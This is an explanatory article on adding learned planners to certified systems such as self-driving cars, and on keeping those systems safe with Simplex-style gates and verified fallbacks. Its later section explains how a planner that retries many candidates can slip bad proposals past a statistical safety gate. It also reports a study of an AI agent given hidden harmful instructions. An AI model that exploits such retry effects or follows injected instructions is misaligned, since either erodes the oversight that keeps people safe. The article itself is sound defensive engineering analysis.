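# Upgrading AI systems with learned components while keeping auditable baselines

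## Learned components, baselines and what an upgrade changes

A system already in service, such as a car, an aircraft, an insulin pump or a chemical plant, has passed its tests, and often a regulator has approved it. When engineers upgrade it with a learned component, they add behaviour that comes from training on data rather than from explicit instructions. The operator wants the new capabilities without giving up what years of testing established about the old system, a problem that ordinary software updates raise only mildly. A common approach is to keep the tested version as a baseline, which can take over when the new component fails or serve as the standard for judging it.

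Suppose a carmaker sells a car that drives itself on motorways. Engineers wrote its driving controller by hand, as rules for keeping a gap, changing lanes and braking. A regulator approved the car for dry, divided roads in daylight, and these approved conditions are called its operational design domain. The controller is safe but overly cautious, and it gets stuck at busy junctions waiting for a gap. The carmaker therefore trains a neural network on recorded driving to propose the car's path over the next few seconds, and wants to install it. This network, called a planner, is the learned component, and the hand-written controller is the baseline.

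Some real products are already built roughly this way. NVIDIA describes its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end AI stack with a "parallel classical safety stack". Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that an evaluator returns control to the simpler, rules-based system when confidence is low, according to TechInformed's *CES 2026* (2026). Huang also said that NVIDIA would keep updating the learned model. The CLA is less autonomous than the imagined car, since its driver must stay ready to take control.

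Before the planner may drive, the maker has to show that the changed car is acceptably safe. Part of that work is verification and validation. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus study by an American expert committee, defines verification as checking that engineers built the system to its specification, and validation as checking that the system they built is fit for its purpose. A car that keeps the two-second gap to the vehicle ahead required by its specification passes verification on that point, but it fails validation if two seconds turns out to be too short for stopping behind a lorry. In certification, an authority formally accepts the evidence that a system meets the rules for its field. The maker often presents that evidence as a safety case, a structured argument in which each claim ("the car does not hit stationary vehicles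 on approved roads") is supported by reasoning and by test results or analyses that a reviewer can inspect.

### How training breaks the chain from requirement to code

Conventional assurance depends on traceability. Engineers start from a requirement for the whole car, such as the two-second gap, and divide it into requirements for modules. For example, the radar must measure distance to a stated precision, and the speed controller must brake when the gap falls short. The engineers link each module requirement to the code that implements it and to tests whose results are recorded. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) describes the result as a graph that connects every requirement to its evidence. An auditor can trace the two-second requirement to the code, or trace an odd line of code back to the requirement behind it.

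With the planner, that path ends halfway. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on the same kind of chain for aircraft, and its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the links as broken when the implementation is learned. A designer cannot derive requirements that describe a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or show that the weights cover the requirement above them. Engineers can still measure from outside whether the car keeps its two seconds, but they have lost the usual reason for believing that it will do so in a case they did not test.

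A planner with fixed weights will normally choose the same path twice if given the same recording twice, so it belongs with what the FAA calls fixed and deterministic algorithms. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that a neural network fails the assumption that the same input always gives the same output, but this is true only of some systems, such as language models that sample their answers. The paper also quotes a study of neural networks in aviation that found the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". For a planner with fixed weights, the statistical part comes from training, which makes good behaviour likely on inputs resembling the training data. No document settles what should happen on other inputs.

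The data therefore serve as a specification, and the National Academies committee stresses that this specification is always incomplete. Nobody can collect every combination of camera image and lidar reading. Safety then depends on a kind of smoothness, in which an input between two training examples produces a response between theirs. Some learning algorithms do not reliably provide this. Data can also specify things nobody intended. The committee mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on background snow as evidence of a bear.

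Its proposed remedy is to write requirements for the data. Engineers first divide the operational domain into a catalogue of scenarios, such as merging onto an expressway or turning across a pedestrian crossing, and decide how much data each scenario needs and how the examples must vary. They train on a first batch, plot accuracy against the amount of data, and use the curve to estimate how much more they need to reach their target. A separate team writes its own data requirements and collects its own data for verification. An auditor can trace these requirements, but they describe what went into training, so the trained component's behaviour still needs testing. Formal proof is of little help at this scale. As of the end of 2024, the National Academies judged methods for proving properties of neural networks to be orders of magnitude behind the perception models in use.

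### Why retraining can change behaviour anywhere

When an engineer edits the hand-written gap rule, the trace shows which other functions depend on it and which tests to run again. Retraining the planner produces no such trace, and the planner's tasks share weights, so a maker who adds recordings of cyclists at dusk may also change how the car merges at noon.

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured how large such side effects can be on nine chemistry and materials classification tasks. For each task, they trained the same small network ten times, each time on a new random resample of the same training set, and compared all 45 pairs of results. Two retrainings differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they disagreed on 8.0 to 21.8% of the test cases.

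On BACE, one of the data sets, the average accuracy difference between models was 1.8 points and the average disagreement was 16.1%. BACE has two classes, so whenever two models disagree, one is right and the other is wrong. An upgrade with the same figures would be 1.8 points more accurate than the old version and disagree with it on 16.1% of cases. If *g* is the percentage of cases that only the new version gets right and *b* the percentage that only the old version gets right, then *g* + *b* = 16.1 and *g* − *b* = 1.8, so *b* is about 7.2. In about one case in fourteen, the new version would be wrong where the old one was right. These cases are called negative flips, and average accuracy can rise even when there are many of them.

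Retraining a model can change its predictions even when the data stay the same. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained models 100 times on identical data and varied only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. One of their tasks was to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. For neural networks, changing the seed alone shifted individual patients' risk estimates about as much as training on a completely new sample did. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, was often about as accurate overall and far steadier. The instability matters most near the thresholds at which a doctor would change treatment.

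These were small models trained on at most a few thousand examples, so their percentages should not be applied to a planner trained on vast amounts of driving. Engineers can also reduce the effect. When Prastalo and Jablonka averaged the predictions of five models trained on different resamples, disagreement fell by 40 to 54%, though this required five times as much training. Still, there is no obvious reason to expect larger systems to avoid the problem, and a single accuracy figure would not reveal it.

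### Error rates, novelty and assumptions nobody can check in advance

All this matters partly because learned components regularly make mistakes. The National Academies committee compares 97.0% accuracy, its figure for the best vision algorithm on the ImageNet object-recognition benchmark, with an error rate of one in a billion, a common expectation for safety-critical systems. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, said in Frueh (2025), *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, that machine-learning researchers "may be happy with a performance of 95 or 97 percent", while safety engineers want errors near 10⁻⁹. Taken at face value, an error rate of 3% is thirty million times too high. For comparison, deep learning cut the ImageNet error rate from 26% to under 3%, roughly a ninefold improvement.

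Benchmark accuracy counts mistakes per image, whereas safety standards usually count dangerous failures per hour of operation. Many wrong labels do no harm because the next image corrects them, but the gap remains large even after allowing for this. A learned component that misreads 3% of the images from a camera taking ten a second makes about a thousand mistakes an hour. For the car to have one dangerous failure in a billion hours, all but about one in a trillion of those mistakes would have to be harmless. The committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap alone, and that engineers must design the surrounding system to tolerate errors, for instance with radar that still works when the camera fails or with a backup that takes control.

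Better average accuracy would also leave the problem of novelty unsolved. A motorway is an open world, where new kinds of vehicle appear even when the car is on an approved road in approved weather. The National Academies committee wants each learned component to have a detector that raises an alarm at unfamiliar inputs. Such detectors are inherently limited because a network tends to represent only the features that its training task required. If a new object differs from familiar ones in some other respect, the network may represent it as familiar, and the detector will not raise an alarm. The detector that checks whether the car is still inside its operational domain can also make mistakes, particularly if it too relies on learned perception.

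Engineers can estimate how often a novelty detector fails by leaving some unusual objects out of its training data and testing it on them. The estimate is valid only if those objects resemble the novel ones the detector will encounter in use, and the committee found that nobody can check this before deployment. Hand-written controllers also depend on assumptions about the world, but their engineers can usually list more of them.

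To handle novelty, the committee proposes an "outer loop" in which operators detect unfamiliar situations, collect data on them, retrain the component and validate it again. This is sensible, but the upgrade problem recurs with every pass through the loop, because each pass produces a new version that may behave differently in situations unrelated to the novelty that prompted it. Each version needs new evidence of safety, and the maker has far less time to gather it than it had for the original controller.

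### Four kinds of change

How much of the old evidence survives depends on what the maker actually does.

The least disruptive upgrade is to add the learned planner alongside the hand-written controller. The controller stays in the car unchanged, so its test results still apply. The maker must then show that the switch between the two works and that the controller can handle the situations in which the planner hands over to it.

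Replacing a part removes that protection. If the planner fully replaces the controller, the old test results describe software that no longer runs in the car. The requirements may still apply, as may the tests of the unchanged brakes and steering. Aviation has made this kind of replacement in collision avoidance. According to the FAA, the newer ACAS X standard uses risk models developed through machine learning in place of an algorithm that engineers had designed scenario by scenario.

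Given the flip rates above, retraining may be a bigger change than it looks, even when the code, sensors and network architecture stay the same and only the weights differ. The FAA permits a designer to record data in service and use them to train an improved version, but each version must go through safety assurance before it flies. The agency acknowledges that the speed of assurance therefore limits the speed of updates.

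A component that learns in service changes its weights while it operates, so there may be no fixed version to test. The FAA calls this "learning AI" and uses "learned AI" for systems that stay fixed between releases. Because nobody can qualify every version of a learning system, assurance would have to cover the learning process itself, which the FAA treats as a matter for research. Operators can often avoid this problem by collecting data in service, retraining offline and issuing each retrained version as an ordinary release.

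### The two jobs of a baseline

The hand-written controller in the motorway car can do two separate jobs. The first is to act as a fallback controller, taking over during operation when the planner becomes unreliable. It must be on board, ready to act and simple enough to verify. It doesn't have to drive well, and stopping the car on the hard shoulder may be enough. But it must be able to take over at whatever position and speed the planner leaves the car. If all its tests began with its own cautious approach to a junction, it may never have been tested at the speed at which a less cautious planner arrives.

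The old version also serves as the reference for comparison. The maker runs the old and new versions on the same recorded drives to see where they differ. The reference can stay on a server and never control a car again, and it can be as complicated as the maker likes. But its code, weights and settings have to stay unchanged, because it is useful for its known performance record, which applies only to that exact version.

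At the first upgrade, the same software can serve as both the fallback and the reference for comparison, but by the second it usually can't. Once the planner has driven customers for a year and the maker has retrained it, the hand-written controller may still be the right fallback, but the planner now in service is the natural reference. If the maker compared the retrained planner only with the old, cautious controller, it could approve a version that beats the controller but is worse than what customers already have. If it compared each release only with the previous one, losses too small to detect in one release could add up over ten, so a careful maker would also keep the earlier references.

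Some operators have a baseline with a known track record but without the assurance of a simple, verified controller. A company that sells a chatbot, for example, can keep last month's model as a reference and return to it if the new one misbehaves, but that older model is also a learned component with no traceable specification.

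## Keeping a verified controller ready to take over

The hand-written controller can protect the motorway car only if it takes over while the car still has room to stop. Engineers usually decide when to switch using a version of the Simplex architecture, which researchers developed in the 1990s to upgrade control systems while they are running.

### An architecture for upgrading running systems

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories where people were afraid to upgrade. In one anecdote, a research department showed on a pilot plant that a small change to the process improved yield and quality. The line manager persuaded the company not to adopt the change, because the last attempt to modify the control code had brought the whole process down.

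The standard protection against computer faults is to run several copies and follow the majority, but this did not make upgrades easier. If operators upgraded one computer out of three, the other two outvoted it and the upgrade had no effect. If they upgraded two and the new software had a bug, the system failed. Sha and colleagues called this the upgrade paradox.

Simplex avoids the paradox by giving two controllers different jobs. An advanced controller, which may be new, complicated and unproved, normally runs the system, while a simple controller that engineers have verified stands by. Switching logic, the gate, monitors the physical system and gives control to the simple controller when the advanced one is about to put the system in a dangerous state. In a demonstration, the team let audience members rewrite the software balancing an inverted pendulum and add bugs of their own. Their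 changes could improve the pendulum's control but could not make it worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the same design to a vapour-deposition process used to make semiconductors.

In a 2001 article, Lui Sha set out the general principle of using simplicity to control complexity. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with sorting. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, delete or alter any, and then check that the result is in order, which takes much less work than sorting. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever bugs the fast program contains.

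A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, since there is often no way to tell whether it is the right command. Sha's gate instead checks the state the command would lead to, and lets the command through if the simple controller could still cope with that state. Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the 747, by then in service for more than 25 years. The 777's normal controller is conventional software, but the same design suits learned components too. An operator can also use an old, approved version as the fallback, and its long record is a good reason to choose it.

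### Safe states and recoverable states

The gate depends on the difference between the safe set and the recoverable set. The safe set contains every state that meets the safety requirement now. For a car approaching a stationary lorry, these are all the combinations of speed and distance at which the car has not yet hit the lorry. The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe from now on. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from the lorry, is in the safe set. But if its fallback can only brake, at 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop, so it is outside the recoverable set and will crash.

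The gate therefore has to act at the edge of the recoverable set. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, slides on Sha's 2001 article, Foo compares waiting for the edge of the safe set to braking just before the car hits a wall. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of learned controllers in mobile networks, calls confusing the safe set with the recoverable set a common error in applied runtime assurance.

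*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines recoverable states and actions exactly. Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the state that follows from taking action *a* in state *s*, and let *β*(*s*) be the fallback's action in that state. The recoverable set *R* is the largest set that contains no unsafe state and that the fallback never leaves, so whenever *s* is in *R*, *f*(*s*, *β*(*s*)) is too. An action is recoverable if it leads to a state in *R*, and the gate must reject every action that is not. Because the definition does not refer to the learned component, a maker might be able to replace that component without redoing the safety argument.

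A single formula gives the recoverable set for a braking car. For systems with linear dynamics, according to Foo, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls steadily while the fallback is in control. The states below a given level of this function form an ellipsoid, and a system that starts inside it stays inside. Engineers use the largest ellipsoid that fits within the safe set. Chemical plants rarely have an exact model, so engineers may have to find the recoverable set by experiment.

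A stronger fallback can recover from more states. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* requires the fallback to have more control authority than the learned controller, since otherwise it could not undo what that controller did. The car does not need this much, because brakes limited to 2 m/s², the same as the planner's acceleration, could still stop it from 20 m/s if they had 100 m to do it. In a naturally unstable system, such as a balancing pendulum, a weak fallback may recover from hardly any states. *Learning When to Act* (2026) therefore sets its gate to intervene before the angle at which the backup controller would be pushing as hard as it can.

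### Where the car has to switch

Suppose the car is driving at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry. The gate checks every 0.1 seconds, the fallback brakes at 5 m/s², and the planner can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The distance needed to stop from speed *v* with deceleration *b* is *v*²/(2*b*), which here is 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m. At this speed, the edge of the recoverable set is therefore 40 m from the lorry.

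The gate cannot wait until the car is 40 m away, because the planner stays in control until the next check and could spend that time accelerating as hard as possible. In the worst case:

- the car covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m before the next check;
- its speed by then is 20 + 2 × 0.1 = 20.2 m/s;
- stopping from that speed takes 20.2²/(2 × 5) = 40.80 m.

The total is 42.81 m. If the lorry is at least that far away, the gate can safely leave the planner in control for another 0.1 seconds; otherwise, the fallback must start braking now. Of the extra 2.8 m, about 2 m is the distance covered between checks and 0.8 m is the extra stopping distance from a higher speed. A gate that checked only every half second would have to switch at about 54.4 m.

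This version of the gate assumes that the planner will take the worst possible action. As Phan and colleagues point out, the gate can also simulate the action the planner has proposed. If the planner proposes to hold the car's speed, the gate can wait until 42.0 m, and if it proposes to brake gently at 1 m/s², until 41.6 m. When the system's response is uncertain, the gate has to compute and check every state the car might reach. All these distances assume that the brakes reach full force instantly and that the car measures its distance to the lorry exactly, so the gate needs extra distance to allow for any delay or measurement error.

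### Retraining while the fallback drives

In the original Simplex design, once the system switched to the verified controller, the advanced controller stayed off until somebody turned it back on. A planner that made one bad proposal would be off for the rest of the journey. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex returns control to the learned controller automatically and retrains it in the meantime.

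While the fallback is in control, the neural network keeps proposing actions in shadow mode. The system simulates each proposal one step ahead and scores it on performance, or gives it a large penalty if it would lead outside the recoverable set. It updates the network's weights after every step. The fallback returns control to the network only when the system is well inside the recoverable set.

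Phan and colleagues tried this on a simulated rover crossing a field of obstacles. The fallback had to take over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the network about 71,000 retraining updates. They then tested the network without the fallback, from the same 1,000 starting points before and after retraining. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs, down from 100, and reached the target in 970, up from 865. Three million more steps of the original training helped less than these 71,000 updates. After 20,000 updates, however, the network proposed fewer dangerous actions but ran out of time more often than before.

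A separate experiment with an inverted pendulum showed a risk of training behind a gate. When the researchers replaced each dangerous proposal with a safe action and trained the network on that action, the resulting controllers made an unrecoverable proposal in each of 1,000 test runs. Networks penalized for their own dangerous proposals made none. A learned component that is never trained on the consequences of its mistakes may come to depend on the gate.

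The network keeps learning while the car is in use, so the maker has no fixed version to test and cannot predict how well it will drive. However, the gate can still keep the car safe.

### An unproved fallback with a stored plan

Simplex normally requires engineers to verify the fallback in advance, which can be very difficult for a complex system. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed this requirement by checking the fallback's plans as the system runs.

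At each step the learned controller proposes a command, and the fallback extends it into a complete plan. In the car, the plan might be to follow the planner for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a halt and stay there. The gate simulates the plan and accepts it only if the car stays safe throughout and would remain safe if it repeated the plan's last command forever. If the gate accepts the plan, it stores the plan and carries out the first command. If it rejects the plan, or the calculation takes too long, it continues with the plan it stored earlier.

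The safety proof is short. If the system starts with a safe plan, and the gate only replaces it with another safe plan, there is always a safe plan to follow. This holds however bad either controller is, as long as the gate is correct and its model of the system is accurate. A poor fallback does reduce performance, because the gate rejects plans that a better fallback would have made safe.

In one simulation, 12 robots started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side. The gate rejected the proposed plan 10 times, and every robot arrived. No two robots came closer than 1.724 units, and the required minimum was 1.7. A second simulation had F-16 fighters flying towards each other. The fallback was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for drones, whose designers had mainly analysed encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks acting alone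 let two pass within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept the aircraft at least 1,602 feet apart.

With four aircraft, the original networks were safe but kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet of each other, so they strayed less from their intended routes. With 15 aircraft, the original networks were unsafe, while Black-Box Simplex kept a minimum separation of 1,500.5 feet.

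A margin of half a foot means little outside a simulation in which the gate's model matches the aircraft exactly. Speed could also be an obstacle. On a laptop, the gate simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the system made a decision every two seconds. At that rate, without parallel computing, the gate could forecast only about seven seconds ahead for 15 aircraft. If the calculation took too long, the stored plan would still keep the aircraft safe, but they might spend much of their time following it.

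### Adjusting commands instead of switching

Whereas a switch discards the learned component's command entirely, a barrier-function filter changes it only as much as safety requires. The barrier function is a number *h* that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. For the car, engineers can use the spare stopping distance, *h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*, where *d* is the distance to the lorry. The filter keeps d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*, where *α* is a constant that the engineers choose. This means *h* must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, so it never becomes negative.

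Applied to the car, the rule sets an upper limit on acceleration *u*:

*u* ≤ *b*(*αh*/*v* − 1)

With *α* = 2 per second, a car doing 20 m/s at 50 m from the lorry has an *h* of 10 m and a limit of zero, so the planner may hold its speed but not accelerate. If the car were still doing 20 m/s at 45 m, it would have to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 41 m it would have to brake at 4.5 m/s² or more. The filter passes any proposal within the limit unchanged and replaces any other with the limit. The Simplex gate would do nothing at 45 m and then brake at the full 5 m/s² from 42.8 m. The filter intervenes earlier and more gently, but like the gate it needs an allowance for the time between checks.

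When several vehicles are nearby, each adds its own limit, and the filter has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step to find the closest command that satisfies them all. Mehmood and colleagues warn that a solution may not exist, or that the solver may fail to find it, which leaves the filter without a safe command. Black-Box Simplex can use its stored plan in these cases. Barrier functions can also determine when a conventional gate switches. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses them to derive switching conditions that take little computing power.

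A more modest upgrade leaves the old controller in charge and lets the learned component make small corrections to its commands. Ordinary code outside the network limits each correction, for example to 0.5 m/s² in either direction, so engineers can treat the network as a disturbance of known maximum size. If they have already shown that the old controller tolerates disturbances of that size, much of its safety argument still applies. Otherwise they have to recalculate. A correction that weakened a car's braking from 5 to 4.5 m/s² would increase its stopping distance from 40 to 44.4 m, so the maker might switch off corrections during emergency braking.

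Small corrections can also add up. If the old controller is waiting at a junction with the brakes released, a constant correction of 0.5 m/s² will move the car 4 m into the road in four seconds unless the old controller reacts. The limit also restricts the benefits. Bounded corrections could make the car follow traffic more smoothly, but they are unlikely to enable it to handle junctions that the old controller can't.

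### Tests on a pendulum and a rover

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested Simplex on physical machines. They ran the neural network in one isolated part of the computer, and the gate and fallback in another, so that a crash or cyber-attack on the neural network's side would not disable the fallback.

The first machine was a rotary inverted pendulum, which keeps a rod upright by moving a motorised arm. The controller sent a command every 4 milliseconds. The gate calculated an index that was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The fallback took over when the index reached 1 and kept control until the index fell below 0.1. After a strong push, the fallback steadied the pendulum and the network resumed control. Sending data to the network and getting a command back took up to 3.98 milliseconds,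 so a much larger network would probably have missed the 4-millisecond deadline.

The pendulum's gate checked only the current state, without the one-step prediction that makes the car switch at 42.8 m instead of 40 m. Nesti and colleagues acknowledged that a bad command could therefore push the pendulum beyond recovery between two checks. They left the prediction out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable set was very conservative. They never saw such a failure. Leaving it out is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but a car would need the prediction or an equivalent margin.

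The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove along a 20-metre corridor course and measured distances with lidar every 100 milliseconds. As the rover neared an obstacle, the fallback limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. These limits prevented a collision when the researchers sent the rover towards an obstacle at nearly its top speed of about 3 m/s. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the gate ordered a stop within one lidar cycle. In a simulated attack, they raised the network's maximum speed from 1 to 2 m/s. The fallback slowed the rover near the walls, and it still finished the course.

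Because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor, the researchers set the zone boundaries by experiment rather than calculating them. They reported individual runs without a failure rate, so the tests show that the mechanism can work on real hardware but not how often it would fail.

### NVIDIA's two driving stacks

The Mercedes-Benz CLA, a prominent commercial example of a similar design, runs an AI driving stack alongside a classical one. NVIDIA has documented this general layout and describes the car as a driver-assistance product. The CLA has a five-star rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, and NVIDIA says the car's active safety features contributed to it. But Euro NCAP rates the whole car, and the rating does not measure how well one stack takes over from the other.

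NVIDIA's product page calls the classical perception and planning stack "safety-certified" but does not name the certificate, the standard or the certifying body. NVIDIA also says its safety system keeps the vehicle within defined safety parameters but does not specify them. Neither its announcement nor its product page explains when control passes between the stacks, how quickly this happens or how often it has worked in tests.

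The most important missing detail is the rule for switching to the fallback. Jensen Huang's account, in which the rules-based system takes over when confidence is low, would not by itself make the design a Simplex system. Confidence is a measure of the software's certainty about the AI's plan, whereas a Simplex gate checks whether the fallback can still recover. A network can have high confidence in a wrong plan at 35 m from a lorry, and if confidence drops only then, it is too late for the fallback to recover. NVIDIA may check recoverability as well, but outsiders cannot tell from what it has published. In the CLA, the human driver remains the final fallback. NVIDIA also offers the platform for cars that drive without supervision, where the classical stack would have to take on much more of that role.

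### Fallbacks that take over too often

A gate can keep a system safe but switch to the fallback so early that the upgrade is nearly worthless. If the carmaker can prove only that the brakes achieve 4 m/s², even though they normally achieve 5, the gate must switch at about 53 m instead of 42.8 m. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) observe in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that verification tends to underestimate the recoverable set in this way because small approximation errors accumulate in the proof, so the fallback takes over when it doesn't need to.

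Their method enlarges the recoverable set while the system is running. When the learned controller proposes an action that leads outside the known set, the fallback takes over. The software then tries to prove that the fallback could have recovered from the state the system would have reached. If the proof succeeds, the software adds that state to the set, and the gate will not intervene there again. If it fails, the software searches for a short sequence of commands that would lead back to the known set and adds any it finds to the fallback. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) addresses the problem at the design stage, by designing backup controllers for systems of this kind.

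These methods should reduce needless interventions, and the four-aircraft simulation shows how large the reduction can be. However, enlarging the set in service changes the gate, and sometimes the fallback, from the originally approved version. Each change comes with a proof, but the maker must also be able to trust the software that produces the proofs.

### When the switch is the hazard

Switching rapidly back and forth between two controllers can make a system unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own. Nesti and colleagues also acknowledge this danger. The usual solution is to make it harder to return control to the network than to take it away. In Phan and colleagues' simulated rover, the fallback took over about 0.4 m from an obstacle when the rover was moving at full speed, and the network resumed only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 m away. For an artificial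 pancreas, they simulated the next ten time units and returned control only if the network would not trigger another switch in that time.

A single switch to the fallback can also be dangerous. If the fallback brakes hard for a lorry ahead, the car behind may run into it. The proof doesn't cover this collision if the engineers defined safety only as not hitting the vehicle in front. They can add the car behind to the definition, but this shrinks the recoverable set, and in dense traffic there may be moments when no action satisfies both requirements. Gentler interventions help, which is one argument for barrier-function filters. Researchers have also extended the method of *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2022) to blend the two controllers' commands in groups of robots or vehicles, which reduces the loss of performance when the fallback intervenes.

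### Tasks without a simple safe fallback

An aircraft in flight cannot stop the way a car usually can. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of aircraft could instead fly in circles that do not cross, giving people time to intervene. Their architecture also allows a complicated, unverified fallback, because the gate checks each plan separately. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) covers systems with several candidate fallbacks. All these designs still need some state or manoeuvre that remains safe for long enough.

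Phan and colleagues' fallback for an artificial pancreas can only turn off the insulin pump. It cannot remove insulin the patient has already received, so the gate has to block an excessive dose before the pump delivers it. In their simulations, a deliberately undertrained network proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs, and after retraining it proposed none. But they defined recoverable states only in terms of dangerously low blood sugar. A patient with type 1 diabetes cannot go without insulin indefinitely, so turning off the pump is a temporary measure that gives someone time to act.

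Physical damage can also make a verified fallback unsafe. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a failure may change how the system responds, so the original Simplex design no longer works. If damaged brakes could slow the car at only 3 m/s², it would have to switch to the fallback at 70 m, and a gate still using 42.8 m would switch far too late. RSimplex is their redesign for cases where software and hardware fail together.

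Some learned components, such as chatbots, do not control a physical system, so they have no stopping distance to calculate. The provider may also have no simple program that can answer the same questions. Sha's original method still works where software can check the answer, as with a sorted list or a calculation. Otherwise the product can decline to answer or pass the question to a person, but neither fallback is safe if someone needs urgent medical advice and gets no reply in time.

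## Replacing the learned component without redoing the safety argument

A gate and a verified fallback should make a learned planner easier to upgrade. If they keep the car safe whatever the planner proposes, the carmaker can retrain the planner every month, or buy a different one, without redoing the safety argument. This is much of the appeal of runtime assurance for learned components. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out when the safety argument holds regardless of the planner. It proves that the argument can hold even for a planner designed to cause crashes, but a common way of building gates makes it invalid.

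### Planners that try again

Many gates check proposed paths one at a time with a statistical test, such as a set of random simulations or a learned score, and admit each path that passes. A proposal is bad if carrying it out could leave the fallback unable to recover. Suppose engineers have measured the test's false-admission rate, the chance that it admits a bad proposal, at 5%. That figure applies to a planner that makes one proposal and accepts the gate's decision, but modern planners often generate many candidates and use the first one that passes.

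Suppose the car is in a situation where every candidate is bad. If the tests are independent, the gate rejects all *k* candidates with probability 0.95^*k*, so it admits at least one with probability 1 − 0.95^*k*. This probability rises with the number of candidates the planner proposes, even if the planner isn't designed to defeat the gate. It is 5% for one candidate, 40% for 10 and 92% for 50.

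The false admission rate depends on how the test errors are related. If they all come from one wrong distance reading, the rate stays at 5% however many times the planner retries. If no two candidates are wrongly admitted on the same occasion, the rate for *k* candidates is *k* times 5%, so with 20 candidates a false admission is certain. Engineers rarely know which case they have, so a rate for single proposals is a poor guide to the rate for a planner that makes 50.

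*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured a related effect in language models solving mathematics problems. Human experts re-examined some of the answers that an automatic checker had passed. Of these, 28% were wrong when the model had needed two attempts to get a pass, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Some of this increase probably reflects harder problems, on which the model produces few right answers for the checker to find. But a planner is also likely to need the most attempts in the hardest traffic.

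One repair is to divide the allowed error rate among the candidates. If the planner may offer at most 50, the gate can test each at 0.1%, and the chance of admitting any bad one stays within 5% however the errors are related. This stricter test will reject more good paths. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) divides the error rate this way for predictions from a learned world model, but requires the pool to be fixed in advance. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which tests policies for clinical decisions, warns that anyone who adds candidates after seeing the failures needs a new argument for validity. A planner that composes a new path after each rejection is adding candidates in much the same way.

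A gate's rejections can change a component's later behaviour too. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) ran an AI agent on 389 tasks with and without a gate, with hidden instructions in its data meant to make it do harm. With the stricter of two gates, 34 attacks failed that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with it. For the more lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Engineers who measure a gate's error rates on proposals from an ungated component may therefore misjudge the risk once the gate starts blocking proposals.

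### Certifying a set of actions

Before the planner chooses an action, Wan and colleagues' gate computes a set of actions that it can certify together. The planner may pick any action in the set. If it picks an action outside the set, or if the set is empty, the fallback takes over.

Suppose the car approaching the stationary lorry has a fallback that brakes at 5 m/s² and a check every 0.1 seconds. The gate measures the distance as 45 ± 1.5 m and the speed as 20 ± 0.2 m/s, and uses the worst values, 43.5 m and 20.2 m/s. From there the car could accelerate at about 1.6 m/s² until the next check and still have room to stop, so the certified set runs from full braking up to 1.6 m/s². The planner can test a thousand candidates against that limit. As long as the true distance and speed are within the measured ranges, every acceleration in the set leaves room to stop. The gate therefore has one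 chance of being wrong per decision instead of one per candidate.

Barrier-function filters already work this way when they can measure the state exactly, because their limit on acceleration defines a set. *SafeCommit* (2026) applies the same idea to software agents, which may take an action only if it is safe in every state of the world they have not ruled out.

The theorem has two parts. Let *x* be the true state, *V*(*x*) the set of actions that are not bad in that state, and *Â* the set that the gate certifies. The first part concerns a single decision:

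worst case over all planners of P(the car carries out a bad proposal) = P(*Â* ⊄ *V*(*x*))

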